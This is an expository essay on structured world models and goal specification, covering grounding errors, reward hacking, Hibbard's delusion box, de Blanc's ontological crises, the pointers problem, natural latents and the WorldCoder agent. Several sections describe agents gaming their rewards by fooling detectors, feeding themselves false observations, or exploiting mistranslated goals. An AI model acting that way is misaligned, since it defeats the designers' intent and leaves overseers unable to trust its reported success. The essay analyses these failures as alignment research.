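# Structured world models as a basis for interpretable and specifiable agent objectives

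## What a structured world model is, and what it might do for goals

An agent that plans ahead uses a world model to predict what its actions will do. Given the current state and an action, the model predicts the next state. In many agents that learn from images, the state is a long list of unlabelled numbers produced by training. In a structured world model, the state consists of explicit objects, properties, relations or causal variables. The hope is that people can read such a state, check it against the world, and write the agent's goals in the same terms. How well this works depends on details that are easiest to see in a small example.

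### One state written two ways

Take a warehouse robot that must put parcel 1 on shelf 3. Parcel 1 lies on a conveyor belt, parcel 2 is on shelf 2, and the robot stands at the belt with an empty gripper. A structured model might hold this state as follows:

```
Objects:  robot, belt, parcel_1, parcel_2, shelf_1, shelf_2, shelf_3
Facts:    At(robot, belt)
          HandEmpty(robot)
          On(parcel_1, belt)
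          On(parcel_2, shelf_2)
```

Each fact in the list is a predicate, a statement about the state that is true or false. By convention, any fact missing from the list counts as false. The goal is a single line in the same form: `On(parcel_1, shelf_3)`.

An unlabelled model of the same scene might hold 512 numbers, z = (0.13, −1.02, 0.88, …, 0.47), none of which stands for parcel 1 on its own. To give this agent the goal, a designer could photograph parcel 1 on shelf 3, turn the photo into a target vector z\*, and have the agent choose actions that shrink the distance between z and z\*. But the photo also shows where parcel 2 stood that day and how the robot's arm hung, and the distance depends on those details too. The designer could instead train a second network to score vectors, using examples of parcels on right and wrong shelves. Either way, the goal consists of examples, and people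 have to test the agent to find out what the goal amounts to in a new situation. Kim (2026) makes a similar point about the models themselves in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*: a state split into persistent entities can be easier to intervene on and reason about than one dense vector, even where the vector predicts well.

The example makes the contrast look cleaner than it is. Explicit predicates need not come with names. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) describes a system that learns its predicates from images as a string of zeros and ones, and its user supplies the goal as a picture. Its rules have a logical form, but someone still has to work out what each digit stands for. Vectors, meanwhile, can in principle be readable. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) sets out a strict condition for a network's internal vector to contain a complete world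 model, which is that the value of some simpler description must fully determine the network's output. With such a description, people could predict what an edit to the vector would do. The paper treats this as unlikely for something like ChatGPT and possible for small synthetic tasks.

### Five parts, and how each can fail alone

We can divide the agent into five parts. Grounding turns sensor data into objects and truth values of predicates. The ontology is the set of kinds of objects, properties and relations that the model can represent, which here includes robots, parcels, shelves, `On` and `At`. The transition function maps a state and an action to the next state. The objective is what designers build or train the agent to bring about. The planner searches the world model for actions that serve the objective.

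In the notation that Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, uses for robots, the transition function gives each action a set of preconditions, a set of facts to add and a set of facts to delete:

```
Place(parcel_1, shelf_3)
  requires:  Holding(parcel_1), At(robot, shelf_3)
  adds:      On(parcel_1, shelf_3), HandEmpty(robot)
  deletes:   Holding(parcel_1)
```

If the required facts are all in the state s, the next state is s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add, and all other facts stay the same. With similar rules for picking up and moving, a planner finds a three-step plan: pick up parcel 1, go to shelf 3, place it. Quartey notes that such a plan is correct relative to its specification, grounding and action model, any of which can be wrong.

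Grounding can be wrong even when the vocabulary, rules, goal and search are all correct. Suppose parcel 1 is on shelf 2 but appears to the camera to be on shelf 3. The detector returns true for `On(parcel_1, shelf_3)`, and the robot stops. The log looks correct, so someone has to compare it with a photograph to find the fault. Treating missing facts as false can cause another error, because a parcel that the camera fails to detect may still be there.

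*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) measured how much grounding can matter. It gave a symbolic planner the rules of two simulated settings, and vision-language models, which take both images and text, supplied the truth values by answering yes-or-no questions about the picture. With coloured blocks on a table, the planner solved 46% of tasks, against 9% when the same models chose actions directly. In a simulated household, the planner solved 5%, against 34% for the models acting directly. The stronger models judged predicates such as `on` and `leftOf` almost perfectly among the blocks, but in the household even the strongest stayed below 90% accuracy on `nextto`, `open` and `reachable`. An episode could need up to 120 such judgements, and one wrong value can make the planner's state description unusable. With 99% accuracy per judgement and independent errors, all 120 would be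 right in only about 30% of episodes. Newer models may well do better on each judgement, but the errors still compound over a long task.

An ontology can fail even with perfect detectors. Suppose shelf 3 is sometimes full and the model has no predicate for free space. The shelf then gets the same description whether it is full or empty, even though the `Place` action works only when there is room. Rewriting the rule for `Place` can't fix this, because the vocabulary has no term for free space. Such an ontology is misspecified, meaning that it lacks, merges or wrongly divides distinctions that matter for the task. Some omissions are harmless (the exact position of a parcel on the shelf may never matter), but it is hard to know which ones.

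*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses failures of this kind to decide when to add a predicate. When its model predicts success for two attempts at the same skill and one of them fails, the system prompts a foundation model for a new predicate that would separate the two cases. In tests in a simulated kitchen, a comparison system had the simulator's own predicates with their true values, so its grounding could not fail, but it could not add new predicates. It solved 22% of the hard problems, with wide variation between runs. SkillWrapper, using invented predicates, solved 40%, and a system using predicates and rules written by an expert solved 58%. One reading is that a vocabulary that describes every state exactly may still lack the terms needed to predict whether an action will succeed.

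If the warehouse model has a predicate `Free(shelf)` but `Place` doesn't require it, the robot will still push parcel 1 against a full shelf. This time the fault is in the transition function, and adding one line repairs it. A subtler error is for the transition function to treat a correlation as a cause. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes a predictor, which gives what is likely to happen next, from a causal model, which supports conclusions about interventions. If a lamp always lights up just before a parcel arrives on shelf 3, a model trained only on recordings could learn a rule that switching on the lamp delivers a parcel. That rule would predict the recordings well but be useless for choosing actions.

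With all of that in order, the robot may still do something nobody wanted. Say parcel 2 now occupies shelf 3, and the quickest way to make room is to sweep it onto the floor. Afterwards `On(parcel_1, shelf_3)` is true, so the objective as written has been no obstacle. A goal about the final state leaves out everything that happens on the way. Temporal logic, a notation for requirements over time, can put some of it back. Let g stand for "parcel 1 is on shelf 3" and b for "parcel 2 is on the floor". The formula (¬b) U (g ∧ ¬b), where U means "until", holds only if g comes true at some point and b stays false up to and including that point. (It permits the robot to drop parcel 2 one second later, which gives some idea of how much care these formulas need.)

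A planner can fail even when the model and the goal are correct. If it looks only two actions ahead, it finds no plan for a job that takes three, and the robot stands still.

### Reward, policy and what a predicate goal rests on

Many agents learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, instead of searching for a plan each time they act. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect. For the warehouse robot, a designer could set the reward to 1 whenever `On(parcel_1, shelf_3)` is true and to 0 otherwise.

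That reward is computed from the output of a detector run on an image, not from the actual state of the parcel. Suppose the detector also returns true when the robot holds the parcel up at a certain angle in front of the camera. This situation and the intended one then both earn 1, and training will tend to favour whichever is easier to reach. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the designers intended. It also occurs outside robotics. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes language models do more of it. The reward still depends on grounding if the predicate's detector is replaced with a success classifier, a learned model that predicts from images whether a task has been done.

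A planner with hand-written rules is somewhat less exposed to detector errors. Its rules contain no action for fooling the camera, so it will not search for one, but it will still stop too early if the detector errs. An agent that learns from thousands of trials can find the detector's weak spot by chance, and the reward then reinforces the behavior that exploits it.

Success rates may not reveal the problem either. In the experiments of *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), hand-made classifiers for relations such as `on` and `under` produce the symbolic state, which is also used to test whether a goal holds. If the classifier for `on` were wrong, both the robot's state and its score would be wrong. Catching the error requires a check that doesn't rely on the classifier, such as having a person look at the shelf.

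### Four claims that need separate evidence

Papers on structured models often claim several benefits at once. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) says that work on world models written as code aims for representations that are "interpretable, editable, and verifiable by humans". Phrases like this combine at least four claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

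The first claim is that a structured model is easier to inspect, so someone can notice what is false or missing before anything goes wrong. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work in text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that explicit entities, relations, preconditions and effects are easier to track and verify. A direct test would plant errors, for instance by deleting `Free` from the rule for `Place`, and compare how many people find them with how many do so using the best available tools for reading a vector. The household results give the claim some support. Because the state consisted of named predicates, Merler and colleagues could compute accuracy for each one and trace the weakness to a few of them, although they had a simulator to supply the true values. Evidence against the claim would be that readers missed the planted errors, or that the names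 misled them, as when the detector for a predicate called `Free` actually responds to good lighting.

Auditing after a failure is a different task, because the auditor already knows that something went wrong and wants to find the cause and a repair that prevents a recurrence. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested roughly this with 70 people. Participants watched a simulated agent fail to make coffee and had to identify what someone had changed in its surroundings, with a one in sixteen chance of guessing right. Those who also saw pictures of the surroundings the agent would have needed to act correctly got 64.9% right, against 26.5% for the others. The experimenters had deliberately made the agent brittle, so its failures had clearer causes than most. The agent also had no structured world model. Its model, DreamerV3,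 works on unlabelled vectors, and a network decoded the pictures from them. A structured model should therefore be tested against these decoded pictures, since doing better than no explanation would not show much. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) offers a finer measure for this comparison. Its participants searched an agent's behaviour using predicates and scored from 0 to 3 according to how exactly they identified what triggered a suspicious action.

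The claim about goals is that people can write down what they want in the model's terms and get it. Writing one line is less work than collecting photographs, but people also need to notice when the line does not match what they meant, and the best test of whether they do is discouraging. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether formal constraints on a robot team's movements would guarantee that it won a simple game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average. They did well on valid specifications but were mostly wrong on those that allowed the team to lose, which are the ones a check is meant to catch. People who knew formal methods scored better but tended to be overconfident, and rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed this kind of logic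 was interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people. Most participants in their own study had little training, though, and the formulas had 17 to 49 symbols, far more than `On(parcel_1, shelf_3)`. Still, a warehouse goal with its exceptions written out (no parcels on the floor, nothing heavy on top of glass) would soon reach that length.

Readable rules do not necessarily make an agent's decisions easier to understand, because each decision also depends on the objective and the search. One way to test understanding is to have people predict the agent's next move. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) did this with 29 participants, first without explanations and then with them. The claim that decisions are easier to understand gains support if people who have read the model predict better than people who have only watched the robot. It fails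 if they can recite every rule and still predict no better, but that result would not affect the claim about inspection. With three shelves and two parcels, a reader can run the search in their head. With three hundred shelves, the planner may compare a vast number of sequences before it sends the robot to shelf 1 first, and a reader who cannot repeat the search will not be able to explain the detour from the full list of rules.

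## Goals defined over a learned model: Hibbard's proposal and de Blanc's problem

If the warehouse robot's reward comes from a camera detector, the robot gets the same reward for fooling the detector as for delivering the parcel. A designer could instead base the score on what the robot's world model implies about the parcel, given everything the robot has seen and done. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) develops this proposal for agents that must learn their world model from experience. Because the proposal defines the goal in the model's vocabulary, a new problem arises when the agent replaces that vocabulary with a better one.

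### The delusion box

Hibbard was replying to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had argued in 2011 that several kinds of agent would choose to deceive themselves. In their framework, the agent sends an action a to the environment at each time step and receives an observation o. The history h is the record of all actions and observations so far. A utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected total future utility, usually giving less weight to the distant future. For a reinforcement-learning agent, u(h) is just the latest reward, which arrives as part of the observation.

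Ring and Orseau then gave the agent a delusion box, a device that alters observations before they reach it. The agent programs the box with a function d as part of its action. If the environment sends the observation o_e, the agent receives d(o_e). A reinforcement-learning agent can set d to return the maximum reward of 1 whatever happens in the environment.

Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it can expect without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most r·p + (1 − p), which assumes a full reward if there is no box. With r = 0.8, using the box is worth more once p exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and the agent can raise p by trying the box out. Ring and Orseau made similar arguments for agents whose goal is a function of their observations and for agents scored on how well they predict their next observation.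 Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs but accepts the problem as real.

### Utility computed on the modelled state

Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first infers a model of the environment from its history:

```
λ(h) = argmax over q of  P(h | q) · ρ(q),    where ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|)
```

Here q stands for a candidate program that may contain hidden variables and random choices. P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the recorded observations in response to the recorded actions. The prior ρ(q) halves with each extra bit of program length, so it favours short explanations. Call the winning program q₀. The agent then computes utility from the program's internal states:

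```
u(h) = Σ over z of  P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)
```

Each z is one possible history of those internal states. The sum weights the utility of each z by its probability given h, which is everything the agent has done and observed. The agent's actions have to be part of h because an agent that knows it has switched on the box can discount what it sees afterwards.

In the warehouse, suppose utility is 1 if g, "parcel 1 is on shelf 3", is true and 0 if it is false. The sum then reduces to P(g | h, q₀). Suppose also that the robot has learned that holding the parcel up to the camera can fool its detector. After it does this, the history contains the lifting as well as the detector's reading, and the model might give g a probability of 0.01. After a real delivery, the detector's reading is the same, but the probability might be 0.98. If the model has not learned how the camera can be fooled, g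 looks probable in both cases and the trick works as well as it did before.

One of Hibbard's two worked examples quantifies the effect on the delusion box. The world contains a hidden bit s that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent observes a bit o, which normally equals s. If the agent turns on a switch, it can set o to whatever it chooses, so the switch acts as a delusion box. At each step the agent also guesses what s will be at the next step, and it receives utility 1 if the guess is correct.

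With the switch off, the agent sees each new value of s and gets the next three guesses right. It guesses the next random value correctly half the time, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the switch permanently on, the agent learns nothing about the modelled state s, and its average falls to 0.5. If Hibbard had defined the goal over observations, scoring each guess against o instead of s, the agent could have scored 1 every time by turning on the switch and setting o to match its last guess.

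For this to work, the agent must learn that s and o are different. It can do so by turning the switch on for a step or two and then off again. If s has not changed in the meantime, o returns to its earlier value, so something other than o must have stored that value.

### What the proposal assumes

Hibbard shows by example, without a general proof, that such agents can avoid self-delusion. However, the example does not rule out every use of the box. The agent only needs to see s once in each block of four steps, right after it changes, so it could run the box during the other three without raising or lowering its utility. Hibbard also notes that once an agent has an accurate model of a fully deterministic world, further observation has no value under the utility function.

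The agent also needs a good model before it starts to pursue its goal, so Hibbard gives it a training period with a different utility function that makes it explore. He argues that the agent will very probably find the true rules in his other example, where three hidden bits normally cycle through seven patterns. He supports this with a program that checked 1,458 candidate sets of rules and found that only the true set, written in two equivalent ways, fitted the pattern. Nobody could run such a check for a warehouse, and Hibbard says there is no known general algorithm for finding the best program.

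Hibbard also assumes that algorithms exist for matching a designer's description to part of the learned model, and this assumption matters more for whether people can specify goals. The designer writes the goal before the agent has learned its model, and so can't refer to the variable s by name. Instead, the designer writes a description, such as "the environment variable that is observed", which a matching procedure then attaches to some part of the model. For a goal like "John Smith is healthy", the procedure would have to find both John Smith and his health. If nothing fits the description, the agent fails or keeps learning in case something fits later. Hibbard does not discuss how the matching algorithms work.

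A structured model could help here, because a designer could see which variable the procedure picked and correct the choice. Hibbard's formulas don't require a structured model, though, and apply equally to one that nobody can read. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) expects future systems to learn models too complex for people to understand, which would make it hard to design in safeguards. He also proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, because an agent that takes its utility from human values might otherwise change people to make them easier to please.

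Hibbard proves that the agent would not rewrite its utility function into one that is easier to satisfy if it discounts the future at a constant rate, the environment cannot read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict gain. This is because the agent judges each change by its present utility function. The agent can still improve its model, however, and better models cause a different problem for the goal.

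### When a better model has no place for the goal

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc described a problem that arises when an agent replaces the model its goal was defined over. An agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not mention them at all. The old utility function takes states of the old model as input, so it returns no value for a state of the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent that works out the objects of an unfamiliar game while playing it could have several such crises in one session.

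A utility function defined on the agent's observations would avoid such crises, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this for much the same reason as Hibbard: people care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

His method translates the utility function. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one and U the utility function on the states of O₀. De Blanc constructs a map φ from new states to old states. Because a new state may resemble several old ones, φ gives a probability for each. The new state s then inherits the average utility of the old states x:

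```
U₁(s) = Σ over x in O₀ of  φ(x | s) · U(x)
```

Suppose a new state corresponds to a valued old state (utility 1) with probability 0.9 and to a worthless one (utility 0) with probability 0.1. The new state's utility is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

De Blanc chooses φ by measuring how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. He adds a second map, from old states to new ones. The procedure takes a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back. It then compares this result with the new model's direct prediction. It makes the same comparison in the opposite direction and also compares the observations that the two models predict. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and looks for the pair of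 maps with the smallest total, without using the labels on the states.

He tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four squares have utilities (0, 0, 0, 1). It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best result of ten runs translated the new squares as follows:

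| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which old squares a new square corresponds to. The translated utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

The case is easy because the agent can see the right end. If the goal had been to stand on old square 3, the same table would give utilities of (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), and the agent would go to new square 4. That is correct if someone valued old square 3 for being next to the right end. If they valued it for being two steps from the left end, the agent should go to new square 3, which has a utility of only 0.496. Neither model contains information about which reason applied.

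The translation is also inaccurate in the middle of the corridor. Moving right from new square 3 always leads to new square 4, but when the move is predicted through the old model, de Blanc's numbers give new square 4 a probability of only about 36% and the right end about 50%. Some loss is unavoidable because the old model has four squares and the new one has five. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

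### What the averaging gets wrong

An inherited utility of 0.9 can reflect either uncertainty about the world or an inexact match between the old model's states and the new model's. If a photograph is blurred and there is a 90% chance that the parcel is on shelf 3, then 0.9 is an ordinary expected utility, and a closer look will change it to 1 or 0. But suppose the old model only records which shelf a parcel is on, while the new model tracks exact positions and includes parcels wedged between shelves 2 and 3. The map might match a wedged parcel to "on shelf 3" with probability 0.9. The new model may already give the parcel's exact position, so a closer look won't settle whether the parcel counts as being on shelf 3.

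Another problem is that the number measures how similar the two states are in their observations and their response to actions, which may have little to do with why anyone wanted the parcel on the shelf. A wedged parcel is worth nothing to a customer who can't retrieve it. But if the robot can wedge ten parcels in the time it takes to shelve eight, it earns 9.0 for wedging and 8.0 for shelving, so it will wedge them all.

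The method does worst when the old concept turns out to be confused. Because the probabilities in each column must add up to 1, every new state has to correspond to some mixture of old states, even if none of them fits. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose this person's model explains noises at night by an unhappy ghost and silence by a happy one, and the better model contains only water pipes. De Blanc's method would probably match quiet pipes to the happy ghost, since they sound the same, and the agent would try to keep the pipes quiet. On learning the truth, the person might drop the goal or decide that they had wanted a quiet house all along, but averaging makes that choice for them without showing that there was one.

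### Translating goals between a person and a machine

The general problem is called ontology identification. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates it with a machine built to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems to have a precise definition, the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and it avoids the difficulty of describing complicated human values. But the designers still need to find carbon atoms in whatever model the machine ends up with. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem in Computational Agents* (2016), argues that the name covers many problems of different difficulty, and that one large group concerns changes in how finely a model divides the world. De Blanc's corridor belongs to that group, but the ghosts don't, because no finer description of the house contains them.

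Jessica Taylor's *A Sketch of a Value-Learning Sovereign* formalises the problem for a machine that learns its goal by watching a person. The person and the machine have separate ontologies from the start. Each ontology consists of a set of world states, a distribution over starting states, a transition function and a function from states to observations. The person's utility function U_H is defined over histories of the person's states. Once the machine has inferred U_H, it could imitate the person. It could also search for plans that look good in the person's ontology, which would use its greater search power but not its better predictions. To use those predictions as well, it needs a map f from its own histories to the person's, and it would then maximise the expected value of U_H(f(history)). This is de Blanc's construction applied to whole histories.

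Taylor is pessimistic about this last option because the planner searches an enormous number of histories for the one with the highest score, and it may choose a terrible history that the map translates into an attractive one. Suppose the map is wrong about one history in 100,000 and the planner compares a million. About ten will be mistranslated, and if one of those gets the top score, the planner will choose it however accurate the map is on the others. A learning robot can exploit errors in a detector in the same way, but here the errors are in the translation. Taylor also expects abstract values such as human autonomy to be much harder to locate in a foreign ontology than diamond.

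The translation also matters for inspecting the machine's plan. A person could predict the plan's effects with their own model, but if it uses a technology that their model lacks, they will predict that the plan does very little. They could instead have the machine predict the effects and translate them into human terms, but then the check is only as reliable as the translation. In a reply to Taylor's post, a commenter doubted that better maps between levels of detail would be enough. Facts about a dog follow in some sense from physical data and the laws of physics, but people do not represent or understand them that way.

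### Values that refer to things in a person's model

Wentworth asks what such a translation should preserve. Most of what people value is latent variables, which they infer and never observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. They care about the real values of these variables, not just their own estimates. A person who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft wants it to be there, even though they may never find out whether it is. This leads to what Wentworth calls the pointers problem, which is to work out what in the world, if anything, the variables in a person's model refer to.

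Wentworth describes a machine that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but the pictures rarely show it. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves, and the machine concludes that they want mass killings kept out of the news. Having people rank the machine's actions instead would not fix this, because they would have to predict the consequences with their own, weaker models. Wentworth argues that if the machine uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, and if it uses its own, the variables that the person values may not be defined.

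A reviewer of the essay considered the question important but not very new, noting that it was close to de Blanc's. The reviewer sketched a way to prevent the crisis rather than repair it. The designer fixes a loose base model that contains the valued variables but leaves the transition probabilities partly open. The agent may then consider any more detailed hypothesis that has an exact map back to the base model. In the warehouse, each hypothesis would have to specify for every state whether parcel 1 is on shelf 3, so utility would always be defined. The drawback is that the agent can never conclude that the base model was wrong about what exists. An agent with a goal about ghosts, for example, would consider only hypotheses in which ghosts exist.

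*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) instead proposes finding a person inside the machine's model. Designers would train a model purely to predict, use a mathematical definition of agency to find the part that represents a chosen person, infer that person's utility function over the model's internal states, and only then let the machine plan. The paper lists serious obstacles. It is unclear, even in principle, how to identify the computations that a neural network represents. The search might rate a chess program or a thermometer as a better example of an agent than a human being. If the model's ontology is very different from ours, a preference for simple utility functions could favour strange ones. *The AI Is the Model* raises the more basic objection that the atoms that make up a person do not determine a single correct utility function or a single correct level of description.

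### Natural latents as a partial answer

Some concepts seem to survive changes of theory. Physicists still use temperature, though their account of matter has changed several times. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concept is a function of whatever concepts another agent uses. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses its own latent variables to explain how the two parts are connected.

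Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

```
Mediation:   given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent
Redundancy:  Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂
```

Temperature in a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated portions of the gas, either one is enough to estimate the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion provides almost no further information about the other.

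If Λ is natural, Alice can compute it from any latent variables Bob uses, as long as they too explain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Λ can be computed from either part alone, so it belongs to the information the parts share, and Bob's variables must carry all of that information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob's latent variable could be a complete copy of X₁ or of X₂, since either copy screens the two parts off from each other. For Alice to be able to compute Λ in both cases, it must be computable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

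The theorem still holds when its conditions are only approximately true. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals which side was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch.

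This is close to what a designer would want for de Blanc's temperature goal. If the old and new physics make the same predictions about separate portions of the gas, and the new theory explains how the portions are connected, then temperature is approximately a function of the new theory's variables. The old utility function can take that temperature as its input, with little left to average over.

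The assumption that both agents predict alike is a serious limitation, because agents usually adopt a new model when it predicts better. In the corridor, an agent that starts at the left end and moves right three times should see the right end according to the four-square model, but not according to the five-square model. The theorem does not apply to that case unless the designer can find other observations on which the models agree. Small disagreements can also matter, a problem Wentworth and Lorell raised with their own earlier results in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In their counterexample, two agents make very similar predictions by a standard measure, but their natural latents need not match. A commenter on the post questioned whether agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way, and the exchange did not settle the question. A follow-up,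 *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), proves a more limited result. If a variable is approximately natural for a weighted mixture of several models and stays so when the weights change, then it is approximately natural for each model.

It is also unclear how many of the concepts that people value are natural in this sense. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, even approximately. Taylor had already warned that concepts such as autonomy are partly defined by what people value and may not be much use for prediction, so we have no strong reason to expect them to pass a test based on prediction. The known examples are mostly gases, coins, dice and large random samples of dogs. According to *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), there are too few examples, and they are only loosely connected to the mathematics. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*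 estimates that the whole area has between one and ten full-time researchers, so few people are able to add more.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables, over which parts of the world. For example, a designer who knows that "temperature" must be some function of 512 unlabelled numbers has to find that function before using it in a goal.

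## WorldCoder and its successors: environment rules written as code

A designer would find a concept more easily in a program with named variables than among 512 unlabelled numbers. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that learns such a program. A large language model writes the environment's rules in Python, a planner uses them to choose actions, and the results of those actions expose mistakes in the rules. Later systems extend the approach to games with random events and hidden information, and *OPINE-World* (2026) applies it to the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

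### How WorldCoder learns its rules

WorldCoder represents the state as a set of objects with named fields. A door, for example, has a position and true-or-false fields for whether it is open and whether it is locked. The environment supplies these objects, so the agent does not learn grounding. The program consists of a transition function and a reward function. The reward function scores each transition for a given goal and returns whether the goal has been reached.

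The agent begins with at least ten random actions and records what happens. The language model, GPT-4 in these experiments, receives a random sample of the record and writes both functions. A replay check then runs the program on every recorded transition:

```
Fit the data:  for every record (s, a, r, s′, c, d),
               T(s, a) = s′   and   R(c)(s, a, s′) = (r, d)
```

Here c is the goal, r is the reward and d indicates whether the episode ended. A single mismatch fails the check. The system then sends the program back to the language model with transitions it got wrong and asks for a repair. Several candidate programs may exist at once, so a search procedure chooses which to repair next. It favours programs that explain more of the record and have had fewer repairs.

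An agent that has never received a reward has another problem. A program that predicts zero reward everywhere fits its record perfectly and gives the planner nothing to aim for. WorldCoder therefore adds an optimism condition:

```
Optimism:  from the starting state s₀, some sequence of actions leads,
           according to T, to a step where R(c) pays more than 0
           and the episode ends
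```

The language model has to revise the program until both conditions hold. The planner then follows the route that the program predicts will lead to the reward. If the plan fails, some step turned out differently from the prediction, and the replay check then has a new observation that contradicts the program.

Tang and colleagues derive a bound from this. Let D be the greatest number of actions on the shortest route between any two states. Let K be the size of the largest set of transitions in which each one rules out some program that fits all the others. The agent then reaches its goal within D × (K + 1) actions, which is 220 if D is 20 and K is 10. The proof assumes that the world is deterministic, the planner is perfect and the true rules are among the programs considered. The bound covers only the time needed to reach a reward, so the final program may still be wrong about anything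 the successful plan did not involve.

WorldCoder needed very little experience in the 2024 experiments. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it took 50 actions to learn rules that also worked on levels with more boxes, while deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps for two boxes. Writing the program used about 400,000 tokens and cost about $15. GPT-4 had already learned about Sokoban in training, so Tang and colleagues added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned those too. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid games, it learned to unlock a door and pick up a box in under 100 actions. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm had not learned this after 300 million actions, and WorldCoder also failed without the optimism condition. For AlfWorld, a simulated household described in text, the program grew to more than 250 lines.

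### A rule and a goal, each with an error

Suppose the warehouse robot has one successful delivery on record. It picked up parcel 1 at the belt, drove to shelf 3 and placed the parcel there, and only the last step earned a reward. The language model might then write the following invented code, which covers only the `place` action:

```python
SHELVES = ["shelf_1", "shelf_2", "shelf_3"]

def transition(state, action):
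    new = deepcopy(state)
    if action.name == "place" and new["robot"].holding == action.parcel:
        new[action.parcel].on = action.shelf
        new["robot"].holding = None
    return new

# Goal: "put parcel 1 on shelf 3"
def reward_func(state, action, new):
    done = new["parcel_1"].on in SHELVES
    return (1, True) if done else (0, False)
```

Both functions agree with the recorded placement, and both are wrong. The goal accepts any shelf, which a reader can discover by comparing the code with the sentence above it. The error in the rule is harder to see because it is an omission: the robot can place a parcel on a shelf from anywhere in the building. A person might find it by running the code on a made-up case. With the robot at the belt, the program predicts that `place` will put the parcel on shelf 3. Each error then takes one edit to correct:

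```python
    if (action.name == "place" and new["robot"].holding == action.parcel
            and new["robot"].at == action.shelf):

    done = new["parcel_1"].on == "shelf_3"
```

If nobody reads the program, the agent has to find the errors by acting on them. It first tries the shortest plan, which is to pick up the parcel and place it on shelf 1 without leaving the belt. When this fails, the language model adds the missing condition. If shelf 1 is the nearest, the robot then delivers the parcel there and earns a reward of 0, where the program predicted 1. The language model might then change the goal to "shelf 2 or shelf 3", which fits everything recorded so far but sends the robot to the wrong shelf again. Such mistakes waste a few moves in a game, but in a warehouse each one misplaces a parcel, so it would be worth having someone read the program first.

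### How a sentence becomes a reward function

WorldCoder uses the same transition function for every goal but a different reward function for each. When a new instruction arrives, such as "fetch a green ball", no existing reward function covers it, so the optimism condition fails. WorldCoder then prompts a language model to write a new reward function, using those from similar earlier goals as examples. If the new function is correct, the planner can start on the new goal without further practice.

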